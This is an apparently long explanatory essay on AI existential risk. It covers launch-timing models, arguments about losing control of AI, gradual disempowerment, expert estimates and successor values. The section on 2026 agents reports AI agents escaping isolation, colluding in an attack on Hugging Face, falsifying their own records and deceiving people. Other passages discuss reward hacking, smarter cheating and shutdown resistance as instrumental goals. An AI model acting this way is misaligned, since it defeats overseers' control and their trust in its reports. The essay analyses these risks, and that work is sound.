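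These dates depend on what people value. Suppose the risk that a launch kills everyone is 50 per cent and never falls. In the basic model, people should launch immediately, but if they value each future year 3 per cent less than the one before, they should never launch. If life after a successful launch would also be twice as good, launching immediately is again the best choice. In another version, extra years gradually lose some of their value, and the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth each year. People should then wait 8.4 years and launch when the risk is 21 per cent.

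Bostrom's more detailed models assume that safety research speeds up once researchers have the finished system to study. The risk might fall at a yearly rate of 70 per cent for the first few months, then 25 per cent for a year, and much more slowly after that. The best pause before full use is then often between four and 16 months. Hurrying to finish the system can also be worthwhile. In one scenario, the system would normally be ready in ten years and the starting risk is 50 per cent. The best plan is to have it ready immediately, if that were possible, and launch it 1.3 years later. Bostrom sums up this approach as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", but says his models don't by themselves support any particular policy.

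These models overstate the harm of short delays. They give everyone a 2.5 per cent chance of dying each year, because that produces an average of 40 more years of life. But most people die old, and the actual death rate of 170,000 people a day amounts to only about 0.75 per cent of the world's population each year. Even at 1 per cent, which allows for today's population growing older, Bostrom's formula gives much longer waits. For a 20 per cent risk that falls by a tenth each year, the best wait grows from eight months to more than eight years. The change is smaller when safety research is fast. If a 50 per cent risk halves every year, the best wait grows from 3.9 years to about 5.2.

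### Jones's trade between wealth and survival

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones considers a different benefit, faster economic growth. He assumes that AI makes consumption grow by 10 per cent a year but has a 1 per cent chance of ending humanity in each year of use. He says he invented these risk figures to show how the trade-off works.

Americans' willingness to pay for safety implies that they value a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year. A 1 per cent risk of extinction is therefore as bad as losing about 6 per cent of a year's consumption, which is less than the 10 per cent that AI adds. As people get richer, they value life more highly relative to further consumption, and they should stop using the AI once a year of life is worth ten years' consumption.

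How soon that happens depends on the curvature of utility, which economists write as γ. The higher γ is, the faster extra money loses its value. At γ = 1, doubling someone's income always adds the same amount of well-being. At γ = 2, each doubling adds half as much as the last, and no amount of money can raise well-being above a fixed ceiling.

| γ | Years of AI use | Consumption at the end, compared with today | Total risk of extinction |
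|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2 per cent, it outweighs the benefit of growth from the start, and people should shut the AI down immediately in all three cases. A small disagreement about the risk can therefore change the answer completely. At γ = 2, an average American already has six sevenths of the maximum well-being that money can provide, so even infinite wealth would justify no more than a one-in-seven chance of extinction.

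Longer lives change this result, because extra years don't lose their value the way extra money does. If AI left incomes unchanged but doubled everyone's remaining life from 40 years to 80, someone who valued every year equally should accept up to a 50 per cent risk of immediate death. Jones finds that reductions in mortality can make large existential risks acceptable even when γ is high. Much of his apparent disagreement with Bostrom therefore depends on whether AI would mainly make people richer or help them live far longer.

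In Jones's basic model, waiting has no benefit because the yearly risk never falls. Houlden's *‘The AI Dilemma’* (2024) extends the model to let safety improve during a pause. In August 2025 Houlden reported a coding error in the original results. With the corrected code, a pause comes out best in some cases.

### How much future there is to protect

Bostrom's 2003 argument for patience assumes that a civilisation that survives its present dangers could last for billions of years. But if serious dangers continue, it will probably not last nearly that long. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, shows how much this matters, using a model by Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. If every century has the same value v and the same risk r of extinction, the expected value of the future is

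V = v(1 − r)/r.

The future is worth only four times as much as a single century if the risk per century is 20 per cent, but nearly a thousand times as much if the risk is 0.1 per cent.

Halving this century's risk therefore has the same value whether it falls from 20 per cent to 10 or from 2 per cent to 1. The first cut is more likely to prevent extinction, but the future it protects is expected to be shorter. Even removing this century's risk completely is worth only one extra century. The value may remain small even if later centuries are better. If each century's value rose steadily, so that the tenth from now was ten times as valuable as this one, cutting this century's risk from 20 per cent to 18 would still be worth only half a century like this one.

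People who think extinction is a serious danger now, and that preventing it has astronomical value, need to believe the danger will soon pass. Thorstad calls this the "time of perils" hypothesis. Suppose the risk is 20 per cent per century while the danger lasts and one in 100,000 per century afterwards. If the danger lasts one century, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth about 2,000 centuries. If it lasts fifty centuries, the same cut is worth about a seventh of a century, because humanity will probably die out before it reaches safety.

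Thorstad thinks the hypothesis is probably false. Settling space offers little protection from a hostile superintelligence, but an aligned one might reduce the danger by helping people prevent wars and stop new weapons. Nobody knows whether it would reduce all the other risks to almost nothing and keep them there for millions of years.

Thorstad's argument also shortens the delay that a supporter of the total view should accept. If other dangers have a 20 per cent chance per century of ending civilisation, cutting the launch risk from 20 per cent to 19 justifies a wait of less than six years. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, adds that people often confuse the risk in one period with the total risk over all time. Bostrom's single percentage point is a bigger change than it sounds, because for humanity to have even a 1 per cent chance of lasting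 another billion years, the average risk per century would have to be below about one in two million.

A supporter of Bostrom's argument could answer that it works even if a time of perils is unlikely. A 1 per cent chance that the dangerous period lasts only one century is enough to make the cut in the example worth about 20 centuries. This reply is reasonable at 1 per cent, but the same method gives absurd results at much smaller probabilities. On Bostrom's estimate, a century of a fully settled supercluster contains 10³⁸ lives. A plan with one chance in a billion billion billion of saving that century would save a hundred billion lives on average, so the method ranks it above certainly saving everyone alive today. Nobody can estimate such tiny probabilities, and anyone who acted on them could end up giving everything to whoever made the most extravagant claim.

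Ignoring small probabilities would be a mistake, because many small risks can add up to a large one. But the case for waiting a few years doesn't depend on astronomical numbers. If safety research can remove two percentage points of a 20 per cent risk in a year, the lives of people now alive are reason enough to wait. The objection to relying on small chances of astronomical benefits applies more strongly to plans that would sacrifice many generations for a slight improvement in humanity's chances. It also counts against rushing to superintelligence for a remote chance of living for billions of years.

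### Whether delay makes AI safer

All these calculations depend on how fast the risk would fall, which nobody has measured. It won't fall just because time passes. Bostrom lists many ways a pause could fail or make things worse. Research might move to less careful companies or countries, or into secret military projects. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, so that AI would advance suddenly once the pause ended. A pause that came too early might seem pointless and make people less willing to stop when it mattered.

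Under the waiting rule, people should launch immediately if delay leaves the risk unchanged, and they have even more reason to if delay increases it. But Bostrom's list shows only that some pauses would be harmful. Haste can also increase the risk, and his models leave this out when they favour reaching the final stage as fast as possible.

Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2020 that faster economic growth could improve humanity's long-run chances, even if it increased the danger at first, because richer societies can spend more on safety. In an online discussion of *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, a commenter noted that this depends on safety research reducing risk exponentially and fast. If safety research made slower progress, faster growth might only bring dangerous technologies sooner.

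A pause that depends on test results is more sensible than a fixed delay. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, testing the finished system lengthens the average wait from 1.5 years to 3 but reduces the average risk at launch from 15 per cent to 11.5. This works only if the people in charge are willing to postpone the launch after a bad result, and they may not have time to do so. Bostrom puts the leading developer's advantage over its rivals at a few months, so a company acting alone might be able to pause for four months but probably not for 16.

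### Accepting a risk for everyone

Nobody could refuse the launch of a superintelligence the way a patient can refuse an operation. In the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a reader objected that the surgery comparison lets a social planner decide for the patient and ignores much of what people care about, such as wanting the world not to end. Bostrom replied that people can study the consequences of a choice without settling who should make it. That is a fair defence of the research, but it means that even a correct calculation wouldn't show that a company has the right to launch.

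How much risk is worth taking also depends on how long a person has left to live. Suppose that superintelligence would give everyone 20 more healthy years. An 80-year-old with eight years left would gain on average from any launch with a risk of death below 71 per cent. For a child with 70 years left, the limit would be 22 per cent. Bostrom acknowledges that people's interests conflict in this way, and argues that giving priority to the worst off would favour an earlier launch, because people who are old, ill or poor have less to lose.

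In Jones's model, poorer people should also accept more risk in return for growth. At γ = 2, someone who consumes half as much as the average American should accept a yearly extinction risk of up to 4 per cent to start using the AI, while someone who consumes twice the average should accept at most 0.8 per cent. But this supports launching for the sake of the poor only if they would share in the new wealth.

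Averages can also hide who is harmed. Bostrom mentions that the risk in his model could stand for the share of people who die, instead of the chance that everyone does. Suppose a launch would kill 97 out of every 100 people and give the other three 1,400 years each. The survivors would have 4,200 years between them, compared with 4,000 for the whole group without the launch. Total life expectancy would rise, yet almost anyone would call the launch mass murder. Bostrom's later models give less weight to very long lives, which would count against this launch, but they don't include a right to refuse it.

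In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström interprets Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerationism, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Another reader objected that the same reasoning would have justified earlier generations in gambling everything on slim hopes of immortality. Suppose medieval villagers with 30 years left had been offered a 5 per cent chance of living for 1,400 years and a 95 per cent chance of human extinction. The gamble would have more than doubled their life expectancy, to 70 years. If they had taken it, humanity would almost certainly have died out, and nobody alive today would have been born.

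A third reader answered that most people care far more about their living relatives than about distant descendants, and cited a survey in which people did not find human extinction uniquely bad. That may well be how people feel, but it doesn't establish what they are entitled to do to others. Many of those with the most to lose from a failed launch are living children, who are too young to have a say.

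## How control could be lost

Calculations about when to launch superintelligence take the risk of catastrophe as given. The best-known argument that this risk is extremely high is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They argue that a superintelligence built by present methods would kill everyone even if it did not hate people, because it would want things that leave no room for them and would be able to get those things. They also think people would have only one attempt at getting its goals right, since a superintelligence with the wrong goals would not let anyone correct it.

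The argument that people could lose control of AI has four steps. First, training rewards an AI's behaviour but doesn't settle which goals produce that behaviour. Second, a highly intelligent AI can have almost any goal. Third, most goals give an AI reasons to gain resources and avoid shutdown. Fourth, once AIs do AI research, their abilities may grow faster than people can find and correct mistakes. An AI doesn't need feelings to have a goal in this sense. A chess program has the goal of checkmate because it keeps choosing moves that lead there, whatever its opponent does.

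### What training leaves open

Once a language model has learned to predict text, engineers give it tasks, and an automatic scorer or a human rater rewards the better attempts. Each reward makes the model more likely to act similarly again. The rewards depend only on what the model does, and two models can do the same thing for different reasons.

Suppose a company rewards an AI whenever the software it writes passes a set of tests. An AI will earn the reward whether it aims to write good software, only to pass the tests, or to raise its score by any available means. AIs with these three aims behave alike while writing good software is the easiest way to score well. But if a test contains a mistake, the first AI may lose points for writing correct software while the other two write whatever the test accepts, so training then favours the worse goals.

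In *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, Soares predicts that AIs will end up caring about things that merely correlated with reward during training. He compares this with human tastes. Evolution selected our ancestors for leaving descendants, but people came to want ice cream, and to want it frozen, rather than whatever food best served that purpose. Nobody could easily have predicted this from the way evolution works.

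Evolution is a poor guide to AI training in one respect, because no one planned it or inspected its results. Engineers can choose what to reward, as dog breeders do in Boudry and Friederich's comparison. Reward strengthens only what a model does in training, so training would not teach cheating if scorers never rewarded it.

The scorers used in training are unreliable. Paul Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method that trains chatbots on people's ratings of their answers. In lectures in November 2026, he argued that present training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat and lie to get them. He said that when developers penalise cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly (Christiano 2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*).

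*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* replies to Yudkowsky and Soares that strange goals might still be safe enough. It points out that image-recognition programs classify pictures in ways no human would, yet are reliable enough for much real work. The essay still considers it extremely dangerous to depend on AIs with alien motives once they are smarter than people. A program that mislabels one photograph in 10,000 is useful, but an AI that made a million important decisions a day at the same error rate would get a hundred wrong, and some might be impossible to undo.

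Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that their company's critics offer no standard argument to answer, and that no evidence could refute the critics' predictions. The second complaint is fair for the last step of the argument, since nobody can observe how a superintelligence behaves before one exists. The first step is easier to test. If training does not settle a model's goals, capable models should sometimes break clear rules when following them would prevent a high score, and developers can check whether they do.

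### Whether intelligence brings good goals

Nick Bostrom argues in his orthogonality thesis that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal, including making as many paperclips as possible. Many people expect a sufficiently intelligent mind to see that killing everyone for such a trivial purpose would be foolish, but if he is right, intelligence alone doesn't guarantee that.

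A brilliant engineer who was offered a billion dollars to make paperclips could work out how to do it very well without caring about paperclips. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* uses this kind of example to argue that skill doesn't depend on motive, so an AI could apply the same skill unpaid because it wants paperclips. A stronger version of the thesis adds that such an AI need not be especially complicated or twisted. Arbital stresses that both versions are about which AIs are possible, including kind ones, and not which ones people will choose to build.

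*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* rightly objects that writers often slide from "a superintelligence could have terrible goals" to "it probably will". A language model learns from vast amounts of human writing and may pick up human concerns from it. The orthogonality thesis implies only that we can't count on intelligence alone to make an AI good. The likelihood of bad goals depends on how people train AIs.

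Nick Land rejects the thesis for a different reason. He thinks that whatever goal a machine starts with, it will need to survive, gain resources and think better, and that only these goals will last. He expects a machine that uses its intelligence to make paperclips to lose to one that uses it to become more intelligent.

But a paperclip maker could spend its first thousand years becoming more intelligent and make the paperclips afterwards, so competition doesn't force it to abandon its goal. The argument from competition also doesn't apply to a superintelligence without rivals. And even if Land is right, people are no safer, because a machine whose only goal was to become more intelligent would have as much use for Earth's matter and energy as one whose goal was to make paperclips.

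### Why different goals might lead to the same behaviour

An AI whose goal is to prove theorems cannot prove any once it is shut down, and could prove more with more computers. The same is true if its goal is to cure cancer or make paperclips. According to the thesis of instrumental convergence, a wide range of final goals give an AI the same intermediate goals, such as protecting itself, keeping its present goals, improving its abilities and acquiring resources.

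The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker thinks such scenarios confuse intelligence with a wish to dominate. He made this objection in a September 2026 open letter to the blogger Scott Alexander, who had challenged him to a debate. IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程* reports that Pinker also criticised the assumption that an AI would maniacally pursue one goal. But he takes some dangers seriously, including bioterrorism, cyberattacks and AI agents without proper constraints, and admits that he underestimated language models and the recklessness of the companies that release them.

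Pinker is right that intelligence doesn't make anyone want to rule. But the convergence argument doesn't require that desire, only a task that people might interrupt. A builder can clear a wood for a road without wanting to dominate the birds. Pinker's point about single-minded goals is stronger, because an AI that cared about both its task and leaving people in charge might accept a shutdown, much as most employees who care about a project don't resist when the company cancels it.

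In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow used decision theory to test the convergence thesis. He worked out what an agent with random desires would tend to choose, and found biases towards leaving less to chance, keeping its own desires, and making choices that leave more options open later.

Small examples show how two of these biases work. Suppose that one door leads to a single outcome and another lets the agent choose among three. If its desire for each outcome is a random number between 0 and 1, its favourite lies behind the second door 75 per cent of the time. Now suppose the agent can choose outcome A, outcome B, or a coin toss between C and D. The coin toss is the best option only about 29 per cent of the time instead of 33, because the average of two random values is rarely very high.

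These biases conflict when a plan involves gaining power. Gallow explained in an online discussion that power makes more plans possible, but those plans also leave more to chance. He said he has no idea which effect would be stronger in a particular decision. He concludes that the biases give Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe weak support at best.

Gallow's result is a good reason not to treat power-seeking as logically necessary. It applies less to the AIs that companies will sell, since companies don't choose goals at random. An agent with random desires might be content to do nothing, but customers pay for agents that finish long, ambitious projects despite obstacles, and money, computers and access are nearly always useful for such projects. Companies also train AIs to be obedient, which works against power-seeking.

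Two other papers question parts of the thesis. Sharadin (2024), in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that the thesis needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal, and that the accounts philosophers have offered don't support its conclusions about danger. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals, because an agent that has dropped a goal isn't failing to pursue something it wants.

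But an AI deciding whether to drop a goal still has that goal. A vegetarian might refuse a pill that would make her want to eat meat, because she cares about animals now, even if she could rationally take it. Similarly, knowing that a rational AI could accept retraining would be useful, but developers would still have to build one that does.

### When machines do the research

In July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, which Zvi reproduces in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. They wrote that their companies might be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then improve faster than people can understand or control it. I. J. Good predicted this kind of recursive self-improvement in 1965.

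Whether it would run away depends on two opposing effects. Better AIs do research faster, but later improvements are usually harder to find. Suppose that AI's abilities take 12 months to double at first, and that each doubling takes k times as long as the one before. The first n doublings then take

12 × (1 − kⁿ)/(1 − k) months.

If k is 0.8, the first five doublings take 40 months and the next five take only 13. Progress would keep speeding up until something else, such as a shortage of chips or electricity, slowed it. If k is 1.1, the first five take 73 months and the next five take 118. Nobody knows what k would be if AIs did all the research.

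Bottlenecks could limit the speed even if k were low. If AIs did nine tenths of the work instantly but the rest took as long as before, research would go only ten times as fast. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety organisation Redwood Research, expects a smaller speedup. He thinks full automation might arrive in 2030 or 2031 and fit four or five years of progress into one, according to StationLM's *Dwarkesh Podcast* (2026), a machine-written summary of an interview he gave that August.

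People could lose control of AI even if its progress falls well short of a runaway intelligence explosion. If a proper safety review takes six months and a new generation of AI arrives every month, six newer generations will exist by the time reviewers finish the first. If those generations help train one another, a flaw the reviewers find in the first may already have spread to the rest.

Pinker doubts that intelligence is a single quantity that can keep rising in this way. He describes an intelligent system as a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. Alexander replied in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* in October 2026 that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, whatever the exact definition of intelligence. He compared this to size, where people disagree about whether a short,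 fat man is bigger than a tall, thin one, but nobody doubts that a cruise ship is bigger than both. He also cited research in which a single factor explained about 80 per cent of the variation in AI models' scores on tests ranging from grammar to software engineering.

Alexander has the stronger argument about whether machines can surpass people. Pinker's remark about experiments is more relevant to how quickly they could do it. A superintelligent biologist testing whether a drug extends the lives of mice would probably still have to wait for some mice to grow old. AI research has less of this problem because most of its experiments run on computers, although the largest tie up expensive chips for months.

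In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, the computer scientist Newport rejects the idea of superintelligence and blames the danger on the eccentric way a few companies pursue AI. If he is right about the companies, their systems could do serious damage without becoming superintelligent.

### Losing control without a revolt

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes how people could lose control even if no AI rebelled and no sudden breakthrough occurred. Institutions serve people partly because they need them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AIs took over these roles, institutions would have less reason to serve people.

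If a government got most of its income from taxes on wages, a general strike would soon force it to negotiate. If those taxes provided only a twentieth of its income and taxes on automated companies provided the rest, it could ignore the strike for years. It could also suppress a protest more easily with machines than with soldiers, who sometimes refuse to fire on their neighbours.

The competition that Hendrycks describes would push companies and governments towards this outcome even if nobody wanted it. Changes in one area also make changes in others more likely. For example, automated companies could spend their profits lobbying for weaker labour laws, while voters relied on AIs to tell them what the laws meant.

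Good alignment would not be enough to prevent this. If most people owned no AIs, they would lose influence even if every AI did exactly what its owner asked. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a similar path, in which people lose their jobs, then their independence, and finally the means to buy what they need to survive. It suggests that much of the protection would have to come from managing how AI enters society and making sure people's needs are met. A guaranteed income would help, but people who depended on it would need some way to stop a future government from cutting it.

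Oil-rich countries offer some evidence for the argument, because governments funded by oil are often less accountable to their citizens. Norway is an important exception, as it was already a stable democracy when it found oil and has remained one. Strong institutions can therefore survive when a government no longer depends on its citizens' taxes, though Norway still needed its citizens to run the country.

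The gradual story also assumes that AI keeps improving while society changes around it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises this assumption, arguing that mass unemployment might leave companies without customers, or bring to power a party that shuts down data centres. Torres (2026), in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, similarly argues that people who look forward to rule by AI haven't thought through the transition, since nearly everyone else would oppose it. Such resistance could save human control if it came while governments and armies still needed people, but it would be much easier to defeat later.

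### What AI agents did in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI tested the hacking skills of tens of thousands of AI agents, which can carry out long tasks by themselves. The test designers estimated that 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs were unintentionally impossible to break into in the required way. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

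Researchers from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, and Redwood Research spent six days investigating at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the agents had already worked out how to produce the answers but wrongly believed that the scorer would also check their method. The attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked. Patel's *The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations* (2026) adds that OpenAI had trained the main model to work with other agents and to persist with tasks that seem impossible.

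This fits the first step of Yudkowsky and Soares's argument well. The instructions clearly limited how the agents could complete their tasks. Their recorded reasoning shows they recognised the attack as outside those tasks but went ahead anyway. At least one agent refused to join, and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* shows it describing another agent's plan as malicious. The same kind of training can therefore produce agents that respect limits, but OpenAI couldn't rely on it to do so.

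The evidence that the agents had long-term goals is much weaker. A high score on a test that lasted a few days is a modest aim, and METR found no plan to seize power. However, some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group, which a desire for a high score alone doesn't explain. Their training in teamwork may explain it, but METR didn't investigate whether it does.

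Christiano thinks the incident followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would, except that the agents didn't treat humans as obstacles and did not aim to take full control. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) that in her personal view the incident feels "more than 50% of the way" to an AI takeover, compared with the known cases of cheating six months earlier. She was especially struck by the agents' efforts to falsify records of their own actions. METR found such falsifications, all of them small tests, in about 7 per cent of the records it examined. The agents were trying to fool an automatic scorer, but people would have relied on the same records to find out what had happened.

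Nobody knows how to measure how close we are to a takeover, so Cotra's figure is only an impression. Agents could become far better at breaking rules without ever wanting to run the world, but even an agent with a modest aim can do great harm if it is capable enough and treats every limit as an obstacle.

The investigation also showed how hard oversight can be. The records were so long that METR had to leave much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. METR found that the model made mistakes and often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reviewing, and couldn't rule out that the model had lied. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, and a later attack by agents on OpenAI's own systems was outside the investigation's scope.

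Other cases suggest that this event was not isolated. CBS News' *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say* reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed smaller incidents in which their models had reached outside networks during tests, and that researchers found about 18,000 messages between OpenAI agents on an old German wiki. *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026) reports that when the UK's AI Security Institute tested agents with live internet access, some invented human identities and used them to deceive people. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* notes that METR had already documented dozens of incidents across the major companies. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) rates each incident by how far the agent knowingly exceeded its limits and by what it did to hide this.

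Moody objects to the word "rogue" because it makes software sound like a human rebel. He is right that the word can hide who is responsible, since OpenAI chose the training, the faulty test and the weak isolation. But the argument that AI is dangerous doesn't depend on the agents being rebels. If ordinary training and a badly designed test were enough to produce this behaviour, more capable agents trained in the same way could do more damage.

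The incidents also weaken an influential argument that AI will change the world slowly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that organisations take decades to adopt powerful technologies, and that an AI would have to prove reliable in minor jobs before anyone trusted it with important ones. That describes hospitals and banks well, but an AI company's own computers are an important setting too, and the company runs new models on them before any customer has tried them. About 95 per cent of the agents in the July attack were copies of a research model that OpenAI didn't intend to sell.

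OpenAI has since been more cautious about releases. Singal's *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony* reports that it decided not to release its latest model because of safety concerns. That model, GPT-6.1 Astra, hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope, according to a Reuters report of September 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. OpenAI had already given the earlier GPT-6 Astra its highest risk rating for hacking, "Critical", as it announced that month in *Path to Astra*. That rating describes what a model is capable of, whereas GPT-6.1 Astra failed tests of whether it would do things nobody wanted it to do.

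These events changed some minds. In *It's worse*, the economist Gans (2026) had argued that governments should wait for evidence of real harm before restraining AI. After reading METR's report, he concluded that such evidence now existed.

### What the experts' numbers mean

Estimates of the overall danger vary widely, partly because people answer different questions. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace and colleagues (2024) asked AI researchers in 2023 how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. They asked other researchers how likely this was to happen because people couldn't control advanced AI. The second outcome is one way for the first to happen, so it can't be more likely, but its median estimate was twice as high.

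*Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger and colleagues, 2023) reports on a tournament held the year before the survey. Participants included AI specialists and "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting world events. Individual researchers have recently given higher figures. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic gave one that the Nobel prizewinner Geoffrey Hinton called "not unreasonable", according to Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*. Common Dreams reports Hinton's own estimate, IT之家 reports Alexander's, and StationLM reports Greenblatt's.

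| Who, and when | What the figure measures | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 0.38% (median) |
| AI specialists in the same tournament, 2022 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 3% (median) |
| AI researchers, 2023 | AI causes extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power | 5% (median) |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Failure to control AI causes such an outcome | 10% (median) |
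| Alexander, June 2026 | AI causes human extinction | 20% |
| Greenblatt, August 2026 | Some form of AI takeover by 2040 | 35–40% |
| Hubinger, September 2026 | AI wipes out humanity within ten years | More than 10% |
| Hinton, reported in November 2026 | AI wipes out humanity | 10–20% |
| Christiano, November 2026 | AI takeover, if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can | About 50% |

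None of these figures comes from a measured frequency, and Christiano says that any number is a subjective opinion. Small disagreements about each step of an argument can also produce a large one about the conclusion. Someone who gives each of Yudkowsky and Soares's four steps an 80 per cent chance of being true, given the ones before it, should put the chance that all four are true at about 41 per cent. Someone who gives each step 50 per cent should put it at about 6 per cent. Neither figure includes the risk from the gradual route, which doesn't need all four steps.

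People who choose to work on AI safety probably found the danger convincing beforehand, which may push their estimates up. But the tournament's forecasters badly underestimated AI's progress. The superforecasters gave it about a 2 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it did so that July.

Prospect objects to the forecasting altogether, arguing that journalists treat the industry's staff as the only experts. Building an AI doesn't make someone an authority on war or politics, and a takeover would involve both. But the critics' objections to the forecasts don't account for the incidents of 2026, which anyone can examine without relying on them.

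Some people who give high estimates don't oppose superintelligence. Torres quotes Alexander as saying that a permanent ban would condemn humanity to "a permanent civilizational childhood or an early grave". The estimates also don't all concern deaths. Christiano counts any situation in which AIs run the world and people can't stop them, even if everyone survives, so his even odds and Hinton's 10 to 20 per cent are estimates of different things.

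## What would be lost if successors had other values

If people lose control and machines with their own aims spread through the galaxy, successionists expect a splendid civilisation, while pessimists expect nothing worth having. Who is right depends on what the machines value and on how much the future loses if those values differ slightly from human ones.

### One missing value

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *Value is Fragile* (2009) that the future "will contain almost nothing of worth" unless whatever shapes it has inherited human values reliably and in detail. He would happily accept a galaxy of beings who look nothing like him and enjoy things he can't imagine. But he thinks such a galaxy would exist only if somebody who wanted that variety worked to create it, whereas a machine whose only goal was to make paperclips would fill the galaxy with paperclips.

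His examples leave out one value at a time. A mind with every human value except a dislike of repetition might find the best possible experience and replay it forever. A mind that wanted to feel loved, but didn't care whether the feeling was accurate, might believe it had found the perfect partner when nobody was there. A mind that didn't value experience might make real discoveries that nobody enjoyed.

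*Complexity of value* separates two claims. The first is that no short list of rules captures what people care about. The second is that losing even a small part of what they care about gives terrible results, just as dialling nine of ten digits correctly doesn't connect you to someone 90 per cent like your friend. The first claim can be true without the second, because something with many parts can still be good when one is missing.

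Boredom seems so useful that any intelligent mind ought to have it. Yudkowsky replies that a mind with a goal needs only a limited amount of exploration. Suppose a machine must choose an activity a million times, and each new activity has a random value between 0 and 1. If it tries n activities and then repeats the best one, its expected total is

n/2 + (1,000,000 − n) × n/(n + 1).

This total is highest when n is about 1,400, so the machine would spend more than 99.8 per cent of its time repeating itself, whereas people get tired of repeating even things they enjoy, such as eating their favourite dish.

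The calculation shows why a machine might repeat itself, but not that repetition would make the future worthless. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters could call a galaxy of endlessly repeated bliss superb, since each repetition feels as good as the first. Yudkowsky's position is also milder than his slogan, since he says only some omissions would be fatal. In another essay, he put sympathy, boredom and consciousness at the top of his list, and wrote that people might want to be friends with aliens who had evolved just those.

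### Whether descendants deserve more trust

The economist Robin Hanson thinks much fear of AI is really fear of the future. He argues that distant human descendants would also have strange values, especially once they could redesign their own minds, yet few people think this justifies controlling all later generations. He concludes that AIs, which humanity also produces, deserve similar tolerance.

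Human values have already changed a great deal. Many people in medieval Europe thought heretics deserved to die, and would have been horrified by a society that left them alone. But some apparent changes in values are only changes in how people satisfy them. A hunter from 20,000 years ago might pity people who never hunt, until he saw how much food they had. Like him, they want food, company and safety for their children. Human bodies and upbringing have kept these wants fairly stable, but a machine need not start with any of them.

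Descendants who redesigned their minds might lose those wants too, so Hanson is right that biological descent doesn't guarantee their survival. But if both routes could lead to a bad future, that is a reason to take care on both. Expecting those wants to disappear eventually would not by itself be a good reason to give them up now.

### Machines that might do well anyway

In a 2018 essay, Paul Christiano asked which AIs would make good successors even if they didn't share their makers' aims. An AI might deserve kind treatment and still make terrible use of the galaxy. Christiano thought people who trust AI to flourish in its own way were picturing children, when they could just as accurately picture companies, such as an automated PepsiCo that might spread through the universe maximising something like profit. He also warned that companies would be able to train AIs to seem lovable.

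Christiano called an AI a good successor if he would rather give it control than take a gamble with a 90 per cent chance of an aligned AI and a 10 per cent chance of extinction. If extinction has zero value, the future under a good successor must be worth at least 90 per cent as much as the future under an aligned AI.

He thought some unaligned AIs might meet this standard, and described an extreme way to make one. Engineers would simulate an Earth-like world until it produced a civilisation, then hand that civilisation the real universe. If every civilisation did this instead of risking extinction, they would in effect swap homes. Selfish civilisations could accept a new home without giving up their own, so he suggested testing the simulated people for generosity first. He acknowledged that the scheme was "completely insane", but it is hard to explain why only our values should count if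 other beings arose much as we did and would treat others as we hope to. The scheme would also cause terrible suffering if the simulated creatures were conscious, because evolution on Earth has involved an enormous amount of pain.

Christiano guessed that good successors might make up for about a quarter of the value lost by failing to align AI, but said that more thought could move his estimate to zero or above 90 per cent. He still strongly preferred an aligned AI, because people could then keep thinking before making any irreversible choice.

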